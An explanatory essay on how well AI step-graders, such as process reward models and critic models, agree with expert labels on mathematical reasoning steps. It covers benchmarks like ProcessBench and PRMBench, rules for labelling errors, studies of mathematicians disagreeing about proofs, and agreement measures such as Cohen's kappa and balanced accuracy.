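# Do AI graders and human experts agree on which reasoning steps are valid?

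## AI graders, expert labels and the rules for calling a step wrong

An AI grader is a model that reads a worked solution to a problem and judges which reasoning steps are valid. Most of the solutions come from language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. A step is usually a short paragraph of that reasoning, and the grader judges each one separately, given what came before it. Researchers check graders against expert labels, which are qualified people's verdicts on the same steps. These labels are evidence of whether a step is valid, but they can be wrong. Most of this work is in mathematics, where people can usually settle whether a step follows.

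Training creates the need for so many verdicts. Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. The simplest reward comes from comparing the final answer with a known one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued for feedback on each step, partly because it shows where a solution went wrong and partly because models trained on final answers alone regularly reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to create the PRM800K dataset. For its follow-up experiments, the team used a large reward model in place of people because more human labels would have cost too much.

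Harder mathematics takes longer to label. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports over 500 hours of human work on 1,860 steps of olympiad-level solutions, about a quarter of an hour per step. *ScalePRM* (2025) calls expert labelling of every step prohibitively expensive at scale, so other models label the steps instead. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one scheme in which a large external model identifies the first wrong step of a failed solution, and the reward depends on the share of steps before it. If the grader places the error one step too late, the model in training learns from the wrong reward, so it matters whether graders judge steps as experts would.

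### Two kinds of grader on one problem

A short case shows how the graders work. It comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. The problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the solution, and the numbering of its steps starts at 0:

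- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and so replaces 208° with −28°.
- Step 3 uses the fact that cosine is even, cos(−θ) = cos θ, to get from −28° to 28°.

The solution's final answer, 28, is wrong because step 2 omits the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The value of cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. Using cos θ = cos(360° − θ) instead gives 152. The experts labeled this solution 2, the index of the first wrong step. They label a solution without errors −1. First-error location is the task of giving that index or reporting that there is no error.

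A critic model is a language model prompted or trained to read a solution and describe in words where it goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave the cosine solution to QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and prompted it to identify the earliest wrong paragraph. The model checked the paragraphs in order and accepted the first two. It then tested the claimed symmetry with an angle of 30° and found that cos 30° is √3/2 but cos 150° is −√3/2. It gave the correct identity and the final answer 2, which matched the experts' label.

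A process reward model, or PRM, gives each step a score instead. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human labels reads the whole solution in one pass and, at the end of each step, gives a probability that the step is correct. Other PRMs learn from Monte Carlo labels, which are made by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often the final answer is right. For the cosine solution, a PRM might return 0.97, 0.94, 0.12 and 0.30 (invented figures). A threshold turns the scores into verdicts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets it at 0.5 and takes the first step below that as the error, which here would again be step 2.

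The threshold calls for some caution because it partly determines how well a PRM agrees with experts. A score of 0.55 at step 2, for example, would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but fail at 0.6. For two of the PRMs they tested, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on their easiest set of problems. Critics have no threshold to set, though their prompts matter. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, that numerical scores fit easily into training but are hard to interpret, while written critiques are more informative but may need further processing before a training algorithm can use them.

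### Right answers, valid steps and endorsed steps

In the cosine solution, the answer and the reasoning are both wrong, but solutions often reach a right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with a right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the competition problems of the MATH dataset, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. A grader that accepted every solution with a right answer would therefore overlook a wrong step in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions it accepted. Accepting what experts reject is a missed error, and rejecting what experts accept is a false alarm.

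*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) asked its annotators two independent questions, whether the final answer is right and where the first error is. This allows four combinations, including a wrong answer with no error that anyone can clearly locate. Zheng and colleagues excluded that combination from their data. It was rare (under 1% of cases), but excluding it builds in the assumption that every wrong answer has a wrong step.

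A valid step may also fail to win an expert's endorsement. Validity, in the sense of *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), means that the step contains no mistake in calculation or logic. Experts can have other complaints: the step is a distraction, say, or takes too long to check. The labels in PRM800K record endorsement in this wider sense. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral:

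- A neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that a reader can verify easily.
- A positive step meets all of those conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

PRM800K gives a true statement that skips a page of algebra the same label as a false one. This seems deliberate, since the team argued for step-level feedback partly because it rewards a "human-endorsed chain-of-thought". As a result, a grader can be right about the mathematics and still disagree with PRM800K.

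When a grader can only answer yes or no, someone has to decide whether neutral steps count as positive or negative. Lightman and colleagues left that decision open while they collected labels, and got their best results by counting neutral as positive. Zheng and colleagues also counted neutral as positive when they trained a PRM on the data. One labeller might call step 0 of the cosine solution, which only recalls a property of cosine, neutral, and another might call it positive. Those two labellers disagree when there are three labels, but the same judgments count as agreement once neutral is merged with positive.

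### Steps after the first mistake

Step 3 of the cosine solution is hard to judge. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but the step also carries a false value forward to the answer.

One way to handle the steps after an error is to leave them unlabelled. In the main phase of PRM800K, which produced about 95% of its labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step in each solution. Lightman and colleagues point out that, without an easy answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake, so stopping there limits the labelling work. Zheng and colleagues give a more principled reason, which is that the correctness of individual steps after an error is debatable. If a step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, later steps can follow the rules of algebra perfectly and still rely on the wrong value. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids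 the problem by labelling prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step, because once one prefix contains an error, every longer one does too.

Other researchers want every step labelled, so they need a rule for the steps after the first error. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) use a rule they call Error Propagation, which also counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it. Under this rule, the cosine solution has two wrong steps, while first-error labelling records one.

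| Step | First error only | Error Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cosine has period 360° | valid | valid |
| 1: cos 568° = cos 208° | valid | valid |
| 2: cos 208° = cos(−28°) | wrong | wrong |
| 3: cos(−28°) = cos 28° | no label | wrong |
| Wrong steps | 1 | 2 |

A grader might reject step 2 but accept step 3 because cosine really is even. It would agree with the experts on every step under first-error labelling. Under Error Propagation, the same output would agree on three of the four steps and have one missed error.

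Researchers differ on which steps after an error should also count as wrong. Pandit and colleagues reject any step derived from a mistake, because a competition solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, is more lenient. It rejects a later step that uses the error as a premise to advance the argument, but accepts one that merely restates the current position. Step 3 does advance the argument, so it would probably fail under either rule, but a step that only summed up the argument so far could fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

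The rules differ more on models that correct themselves. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, which is reasonable if models never recover, but newer reasoning models often do. For example, a model might state in step 4 that cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, go back, and arrive at 152. *AutoPRM*'s rule would make that step wrong, while Yang and colleagues' second rule, Error Cessation, would make it valid because it repairs the earlier mistake. The first-error label would be step 2 whether or not the model recovered, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

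Yang and colleagues also tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that the model writing the solutions later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B judged 98% of the first set correct and 88% of the second. Math-Shepherd, an earlier PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, judged 79% and 27% correct. Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness of the PRMs, which it is for their purpose of rewarding successful reasoning. But under first-error labels, a solution in the second set does contain a wrong step, so a PRM that flags it agrees with the experts.

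*The Answer Is Not the Argument* defines the first error as the earliest one in the solution, even if a later error determines the answer. In one of its examples, step 2 of a physics solution releases a body from height 2R when the problem says R, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, so the first error is step 2. *STEPS* (2026) instead prompts a model for up to three "root-cause" errors and tells it to ignore their downstream effects, so the model could list both mistakes. Under the rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a model thinking aloud can try an approach and abandon it without that counting as an error, but a false claim made along the way does count.

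### Gaps, step boundaries and reference solutions

If step 2 had asserted that cos 208° = cos 152° without giving a reason, it would have been true and led to the right answer, but it would have left a justification gap. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* does not treat an omitted derivation as an error in itself. Zheng and colleagues list missing justifications as a kind of error, alongside mathematical, logical and conceptual ones, but only where the expert judges that the omission affects the solution's validity. *Hard2Verify* gives no credit for a claim that one thing follows from another unless the solution has justified the premise. Under the PRM800K scheme, the label would depend on how easily a labeller could check the claim, and this one is easy to check. A grader that follows one of these conventions will show false alarms or missed errors when compared with labels made under another,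 even if the grader and the labeller agree on the mathematics.

A gap has no obvious location either, because the missing reasoning belongs between two steps. *STEPS* assigns the error to the segment just before the gap. A grader could just as reasonably name the step just after it, where the unsupported claim appears. If researchers count only exact matches on the step index, they score that grader as having missed the error entirely.

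Researchers also choose where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. Zheng and colleagues worked with solutions from twelve models, some of which broke their text into fragments while others ran several arguments together. They removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert paragraph breaks at logical points. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped solutions whose final answer changed. Different boundaries would change the error counts and the first-error labels. If steps 2 and 3 of the cosine solution were one paragraph, one step in three would be wrong under Error Propagation instead of two in four. If steps 0 and 1 were one paragraph, the first-error label would be 1 instead of 2.

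Labellers and graders also differ in what information they are given. Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the correct final answer, which can help people notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing them towards one route. Zheng and colleagues supplied both the answer and a reference solution, because their annotators hesitated over olympiad problems they could not readily solve. The critic models in the same study received only the problem and the solution to be checked. Their task was harder than the experts' in that respect, and some of the disagreement may come from the missing reference. Graders in training pipelines sometimes get more help. One prompt in *Save the Good Prefix* includes the true answer and states that the solution is wrong, so the model doesn't have to decide whether there is an error.

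### Redundancy and the categories of PRMBench

Some benchmarks test whether graders catch faults that leave a step valid. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular faults. The benchmark has nine categories in three groups. Eight involve a fault, and the ninth tests whether a grader accepts a different correct solution.

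| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Repeats a division already done |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Assumes the result in order to verify it |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Adds a 10% fee that the problem never mentions |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Uses x² = x − 1 after deriving x² = x + 1 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | Replaces x³ with the cube root of x |
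| Soundness | Confidence invariance | "Corrects" 1,250 to 12,500 with assurance |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Drops the condition that x − 3 cannot be negative |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Extends the mean value theorem to vectors, where it fails |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | No fault: a second correct solution |

The redundancy example converts 1,000,000 lire to dollars at 1,200 lire to $1.50. One extra step computes 1.50 ÷ 1200 = 0.00125 a second time, and another rechecks the final multiplication. Both steps are true and follow from earlier ones, and the answer is still $1,250. Song and colleagues say that redundant steps do not affect correctness. They fairly object that such steps waste computation and make the solution less clear, but an expert asked only whether each step is valid should accept both extra steps.

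A grader can score the two qualities separately. The grader in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* assigns each step probabilities of being positive, neutral and negative. Its validity score is the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy score is the neutral probability alone. For the repeated division, the three probabilities might be 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 (again invented), giving a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.85. A whole solution takes the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps, so a useless step can raise the redundancy score without lowering the validity score.

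Song and colleagues also ask graders for both scores, but many PRMs are built to produce only one number per step. In the redundancy category, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 5.4% of the faulty steps and accepted 97.4% of the rest. Those figures are close to what one would want if the model were judging only validity. On the benchmark, however, the model scores 50.4 in this category, compared with 73.7 for empirical soundness, and the lower score reduces its overall result.

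The labels in the other categories can also reflect more than validity. In one of the benchmark's empirical-soundness cases, the solution needs a product of sines, but the rewritten version digresses into the formula for a sum of sines. The labels mark the whole digression as wrong, including step 9, which states the sum formula correctly. Gemini-2.0-flash-thinking, a Google model prompted as a critic, gave a score of 100 both to step 9 and to step 12, which effectively treats the sine of 45° as 1 and gets a false value. Both scores count as missed errors under the benchmark's labels, although only step 12 of the two is false.

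## Collecting expert labels and finding out how far experts agree

Experts who follow the same rule can still mark different steps as the first wrong one, so a benchmark needs a way to turn several opinions into one label. Zheng and colleagues describe their method for ProcessBench in enough detail to work out how often their experts disagreed, including on solutions left out of the benchmark. Their figures don't show why the experts disagreed. For some years, though, education researchers have been asking mathematicians whether short proofs are valid, and why, and their work helps explain such disagreement.

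### How ProcessBench turned votes into labels

The problems in ProcessBench come from the test sets of four public collections: MATH, Omni-MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad-level problems). Before any expert saw a solution, Zheng and colleagues had a language model compare its final answer with the reference answer, so that they could include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The finished benchmark has 3,400 solutions, with 200 of each kind from GSM8K and 500 of each kind from every other collection. The agreement figures depend on this even split.

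The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass a proficiency exam and complete a tutorial. Zheng and colleagues told them to check the model's own steps one by one, even though they had the reference solution, and encouraged them to use their own expertise as well as the list of error types. The annotators could therefore apply personal standards, especially about how much justification a step needs. They didn't have to record what kind of error they had found, so it is hard to tell why two of them disagreed.

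Zheng and colleagues first gave each solution to three experts. If all three gave the same answer, it became the label. Otherwise, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. If no three of the five experts agreed, the researchers discarded the solution.

Suppose the first three experts name steps 3, 3 and 5. If the fourth expert also names step 3, that becomes the label. If the fourth expert names step 5 instead and the fifth names step 4, the solution is discarded, even though all five experts think it contains an error. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions over the whole process.

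### How often the experts agreed

For the solutions that survived, Zheng and colleagues report how many experts it took to get three matching votes:

| Problems | Label | Three experts | Four experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | error | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| GSM8K | correct | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| MATH | error | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| MATH | correct | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
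| OlympiadBench | error | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| OlympiadBench | correct | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | error | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Omni-MATH | correct | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |

Experts agree less often as the problems get harder, and much less often on solutions with errors than on correct ones. For more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error label, at least one expert had given a different answer.

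Part of the gap between the two kinds of solution comes from the task itself. Experts who think a solution is correct can give only one answer, while experts who find an error in a nine-step solution have nine steps to choose from. The GSM8K figures suggest that this matters a good deal. Of the 207 GSM8K solutions with an error label, 200 have a wrong final answer, so the annotators knew from the reference that something had gone wrong. People with doctoral-level mathematics can presumably follow grade-school arithmetic, yet for a third of these solutions the first three experts did not all name the same step.

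Experts can disagree about which step is wrong. Suppose a problem is to find the cost of five days of commuting at $4 each way. Step 0 of a solution is a plan to multiply the fare by the number of days, and step 1 is the calculation 5 × 4 = 20. One expert might mark the plan as the error, and another might mark the multiplication, which leaves out the return trips.

All of the percentages in the table describe solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. A figure for everything the experts annotated takes two more steps:

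1. Weight each "three experts" percentage by the number of solutions in its row. There are 207 solutions with errors and 193 correct ones for GSM8K, 594 and 406 for MATH, 661 and 339 for OlympiadBench, and 759 and 241 for Omni-MATH. This gives about 2,242 unanimous solutions out of 3,400, or 65.9%.
2. Multiply by the share of solutions kept. A solution that failed to get three matching votes from five experts can't have been unanimous after three, so the discarded solutions add nothing to the count, and 65.9% × 0.70 is about 46%.

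So the first three experts all agreed on fewer than half of the solutions. The result could be off by a point or two, because the 30% is rounded and may include the few solutions that Zheng and colleagues excluded for having a wrong answer but no marked error. The same calculation for the other columns shows that, out of every 100 solutions annotated, three experts settled about 46, a fourth expert settled about 13 more, a fifth settled about 11 more, and about 30 were never settled.

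Occasional random slips probably don't explain this pattern, because they would leave far fewer solutions unsettled than the 30% that Zheng and colleagues discarded. If every expert independently had the same chance p of giving the right answer on every solution, and wrong answers never matched often enough to win, three experts would all agree with probability p³. A unanimity rate of 46% would then put p at about 0.77. A fourth expert would settle another 3p³(1 − p), or about 31% of solutions, and a fifth would settle 6p³(1 − p)², or about 14%, leaving only 8% unsettled. The disagreement must therefore be concentrated in a group of contested solutions that are either much harder than the rest or reasonably open to more than one reading.

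Unanimity among three people is also a demanding standard. Comparing a grader with an expert involves only two judges, so the closest human equivalent is agreement between two experts. When three experts are not unanimous, either two of them agree, which makes one matching pair out of three, or all three differ. The published table does not show how often each happened, but its figures imply that two of the first three experts, picked at random, would agree on between 50% and 64% of everything annotated.

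These figures measure agreement on the exact location of the first error. Agreement on individual steps would be higher. If one expert places the first error at step 4 and another places it at step 5, they agree that steps 0 to 3 are valid and differ only over step 4, but this counts as a disagreement in these figures.

### The effect of discarding disputed solutions

ProcessBench has one label per solution, which makes expert opinion look more certain than it was. Two of the first three experts would agree 72% to 77% of the time on the solutions kept in the dataset, compared with 50% to 64% on all annotated solutions. The second range is lower because it includes the solutions the experts couldn't settle.

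Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems, which could bias the benchmark, and that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially at olympiad level. They add that the discarded solutions may have been beyond their annotators' abilities. That is a reasonable defence of discarding them, because scoring a grader against a label that experts could not agree on would mostly add noise. But a grader used in training has to judge such solutions too. If the solutions that divide experts are also difficult for models, a grader's benchmark score will overstate how well it would do on the full set.

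A grader's accuracy on ProcessBench is more fairly compared with how often a single expert gave the answer that became the label. The 46% is the wrong comparison because it covers solutions the grader never saw. An expert picked at random from the first three would match the label on between 83% and 89% of the kept solutions. This range somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, because their own votes helped decide the label.

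The annotators probably also agreed more because they had taken the same tutorial and were checking against the same reference solution. Experts working alone, with standards from their own fields, might agree less.

### Mathematicians judging short proofs

Philosophers and education researchers once generally assumed that mathematicians agree about which proofs are valid. Selden and Selden wrote in 2003 of "remarkably uniform agreement", although their study had tested only students. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock tested the claim on 12 research-active mathematicians at Loughborough University and 18 first-year undergraduates. Each participant read six short purported proofs on a screen that tracked their eye movements, judged each proof valid or invalid, and rated their certainty.

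Three of the six proofs contained clear mistakes, and the mathematicians reliably rejected them. One relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. Every mathematician rejected this proof, compared with 55% of the undergraduates.

The mathematicians split over the other three proofs. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that Selden and Selden had presented as "The Real Thing", and another proof, which relied on properties of the number e, got six votes each way. An earlier study by Weber in 2008 found smaller splits. Eight mathematicians judged four of the same proofs and agreed unanimously on two, with one dissenter on the third and two on the fourth. The samples are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but in both studies mathematicians disagreed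 about some proofs, on material that an undergraduate might meet in a course.

The eye movements help to explain how careful readers can disagree. Written proofs leave out many of the reasons for their steps, so a reader has to notice that a step needs a reason, work out what it is, and decide whether it holds. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often than the undergraduates', mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as a search for unstated reasons. If checking a step includes supplying the missing reason, the verdict depends partly on what the reader is able and willing to supply.

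Some of the mathematicians explained their verdicts aloud. One complained that a proof had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Two commented on the proof that had evenly split verdicts, and neither had found a false statement in it. One of them couldn't tell which definitions of the exponential and the logarithm the argument started from, and remarked, "I bet it works". The other thought the proof was probably valid but disliked how many assumptions it left hidden.

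### An overlooked error or a different standard

Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations for this kind of disagreement, apart from matters of style. Some experts may overlook an error that others notice, or experts may see the same argument but hold it to different standards of justification. They add that someone who overlooked an error should quickly come to agree after talking with someone who noticed it, while experts with different standards can understand each other perfectly and still disagree.

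A larger study came close to running that test. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and found substantial disagreement. They then gave those who had accepted the proof a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most kept their original verdict. Some may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but the result is hard to explain if the disagreement came mainly from overlooked errors.

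Inglis and colleagues also found that applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. This suggests that standards vary between fields, though pure mathematicians could also be more practised at finding problems in this kind of argument. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, which fits either explanation, since a specific objection gives a person a definite reason for confidence. The study gives good evidence that standards differ, but because it used only one proof, it can't show how often such proofs come up.

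Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, used more arguments and found more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

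The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study also knew that many of their colleagues might judge these two arguments differently, and thought their own verdicts depended on context. This again suggests that they disagreed because their standards differed, since people who have overlooked an error don't know that they have.

The two larger studies reached somewhat different results on ordinary proofs. Inglis and colleagues found substantial disagreement about an elementary calculus argument, while Weber and Czocher found consensus wherever the methods were standard. The studies used only six arguments between them, so the choice of arguments could explain the difference. I think the smaller Loughborough study suggests that a standard method is not enough for consensus if the proof doesn't state its starting assumptions.

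Mathematicians seem to share a general idea of proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) had mathematicians compare written explanations of what "proof" means in mathematics and found broad agreement about which explanations were good. People who agree on what a proof is can still disagree about whether a particular text is one.

### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

If standards of justification matter, changing the standard should change experts' verdicts on the same text. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reports interviews that tested roughly this. Nine mathematicians at one American university read short proofs that left out some details, such as the definition of a new variable. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented the proof in a lecture, and asked whether it was correct. Later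 they showed the same text, said that a student had written it, and asked for a verdict and a mark out of ten.

Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they came from a colleague and were more critical when the same proofs came from a student. One said that their "default assumption" was that a colleague's proof would be correct. Another would have accepted an omission from a real analysis student but was less convinced by it from a student just learning to write proofs. A third gave an incomplete proof full marks as exam work but might have objected to it as homework. All nine could follow and judge the shortened proofs despite the omissions, so an overlooked error is unlikely to explain the change.

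One weakness of the design is that everyone saw the colleague's version first, so some of the extra criticism may have come from a second reading. Marks for students also reflect what a course is trying to teach, not just whether the reasoning is valid. Still, the interviews suggest a possible problem with labelling a language model's solutions, because an annotator who reads the model as a student would presumably demand more detail than one who reads it as a colleague.

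### Gaps that may hide errors

The two explanations are harder to separate in research mathematics. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and other documents. Referees rarely find straightforward mistakes. More often they reach a passage they can't follow because something seems to be missing. The mathematicians who wrote the proof then try to fill the gap and often succeed, but occasionally they fail and withdraw the paper. Until someone has tried, a referee may not know whether the gap is a matter of presentation or an error in the proof. Two experts could therefore disagree about a gap partly because their standards differ and partly because only one of them suspects a real error.

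Referees also work differently from benchmark annotators. Greiffenhagen found that referees typically focus on key places and anything that looks suspicious, and consider the authors' reputations. Annotators who have to inspect every step of a short solution should therefore overlook less, but they may find more small gaps that a referee would have passed over.

Experts can disagree about rigour even when a proof is well established. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 people, 47 of them doctoral students, to read a published geometry proof and rate how well adjectives such as "precise", "rigorous" and "careful" described it. The researchers then grouped participants with similar ratings. One group of 51 rated the proof's precision high, and two other groups, 61 people in all, rated it low. The researchers didn't ask whether the proof was valid, and someone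 could accept it while finding it loosely written. But a person's sense of how rigorous a passage is must influence whether they treat a gap in it as an error.

### What the votes in ProcessBench probably reflect

The studies of mathematicians suggest that different standards are the main cause of disagreement over short, fairly elementary proofs. It is less clear how far this applies to ProcessBench, where many problems are much harder and annotators therefore needed reference solutions. In 259 of the 759 Omni-MATH solutions with an error label, the final answer was right, so checking it against the reference answer would not have revealed the error. Annotators are more likely to overlook errors under these conditions. On GSM8K, where the mathematics is easy, different conventions for locating the error seem a better explanation. We can't tell from the votes alone how much each cause contributed.

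The value of a majority vote depends on why experts disagree. If some experts overlook errors, asking more of them or giving them more time should produce a better label. If they apply different standards, more votes only show which standard is more common among the people asked, and a written rule about gaps would help more. Of the Omni-MATH solutions with an error label, 26.6% needed all five experts, so two of the five had given an answer different from the label. A grader that disagrees with such a label might have missed a false statement or judged a gap the same way as one of those two experts.

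## Choosing a measure of agreement

Researchers have to decide how to summarise a grader's agreement with the expert labels. Wrong steps are usually a minority, so a grader can agree with experts most of the time and still find few of the errors.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose experts call 900 of 1,000 steps valid and 100 invalid, and a grader judges the same steps:

| | Grader accepts | Grader flags | Total |
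|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say valid | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Experts say invalid | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The grader raises 20 false alarms and misses 60 errors. Raw agreement, the share of steps on which the grader and the human experts give the same verdict, is (880 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 92%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, then

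κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe).

Pe is how often the two sides would agree if each kept its overall rate of acceptance but picked the steps at random. Experts accept 90% of steps and the grader accepts 94%, so both would accept the same step 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% of the time and both would reject it 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of the time. That makes Pe 85.2%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852) = 0.46. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

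The other two measures start from the grader's accuracy on each kind of step. Call its accuracy on valid steps V and its accuracy on wrong steps W. Here V is 880 ÷ 900 = 97.8% and W is 40 ÷ 100 = 40%. Then

balanced accuracy = (V + W) ÷ 2 = 69%,

balanced F1 = 2VW ÷ (V + W) = 57%.

A second grader that accepts every step makes a useful comparison, since it finds no errors at all:

| Measure | Grader in the example | Grader that accepts everything |
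|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 57% | 0 |

Raw agreement barely separates the two. Balanced F1 separates them most clearly because it falls to zero if either accuracy does.

The "F1" in ProcessBench is balanced F1, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary F1 score. Ordinary F1 combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong steps that the grader flags). Its value depends on which verdict counts as "positive". In the example, it is 50% if the errors are the positive cases and 96% if the valid steps are.

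If a paper reports both balanced accuracy and balanced F1, a reader can work out the grader's accuracy on valid steps and on wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the individual steps of Hard2Verify. These scores imply an accuracy of about 98% on one kind of step and 14% on the other. They also found that weak graders mark nearly every step as correct, so the 14% must be GPT-4.1's accuracy on wrong steps.

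### The cost of each kind of mistake

The choice of measure can change which grader scores higher. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two graders on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which contain a violation. Grader A finds 63 of the violations and has 133 false alarms, while Grader B finds 47 and has 69. B scores higher on raw agreement (90% to 85%) and on kappa calculated from their counts (0.42 to 0.38), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

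Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often models misbehave, and A preserves more of the difference between models. B could be better for other purposes. With 917 acceptable responses and 83 violations, balanced accuracy gives one missed violation the same weight as 11 false alarms. In the example with 1,000 steps, the ratio is nine to one. A developer who thinks punishing a good step does as much harm as rewarding a bad one should prefer a measure that counts the two mistakes equally.

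Collot and colleagues also object to kappa because they consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the truth is known. That is a good argument in their setting, but expert labels on reasoning steps are only evidence of the truth. Kappa also has the advantage of treating both sets of labels alike. Swapping the roles of grader and expert in the example leaves kappa at 0.46 but raises balanced accuracy from 69% to 80%, because the grader flagged only 60 steps and the experts rejected 40 of those. When two experts are compared, neither is the natural reference, so kappa or raw agreement is easier to interpret than balanced accuracy.

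### Kappa when errors are rare

Kappa has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on how common errors are. Suppose the grader in the example keeps the same two accuracies but moves to other sets of steps:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 0.21 | 69% |
| 10% | 92.0% | 85.2% | 0.46 | 69% |
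| 50% | 68.9% | 50.0% | 0.38 | 69% |

When only 1% of steps are wrong, two raters who accept nearly every step will agree nearly all the time by chance. Raw agreement of 97.2% is then less than one point better than chance, and kappa is low. The grader is equally good in all three rows, and its kappa changes only because the share of wrong steps changes. That share also differs between benchmarks, and in Hard2Verify it is 42%, so it makes little sense to compare the grader's kappa on one benchmark with an expert's kappa on another.

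Statisticians call high raw agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and some use adjusted measures to avoid it. One is prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible verdicts (*Reading Between The Lines*, 2026). With two verdicts, PABAK is 2Po − 1, or 0.84 in the example. Another measure is Gwet's AC1, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives its formula. With two verdicts, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two sides' acceptance rates. In the example, π is 0.92, so chance agreement is 14.7% and AC1 is 0.91.

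These adjustments don't help much with the problem of rare errors. The grader that accepts everything gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, close to the scores of a grader that finds 40% of the errors. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance rather than repairing kappa.

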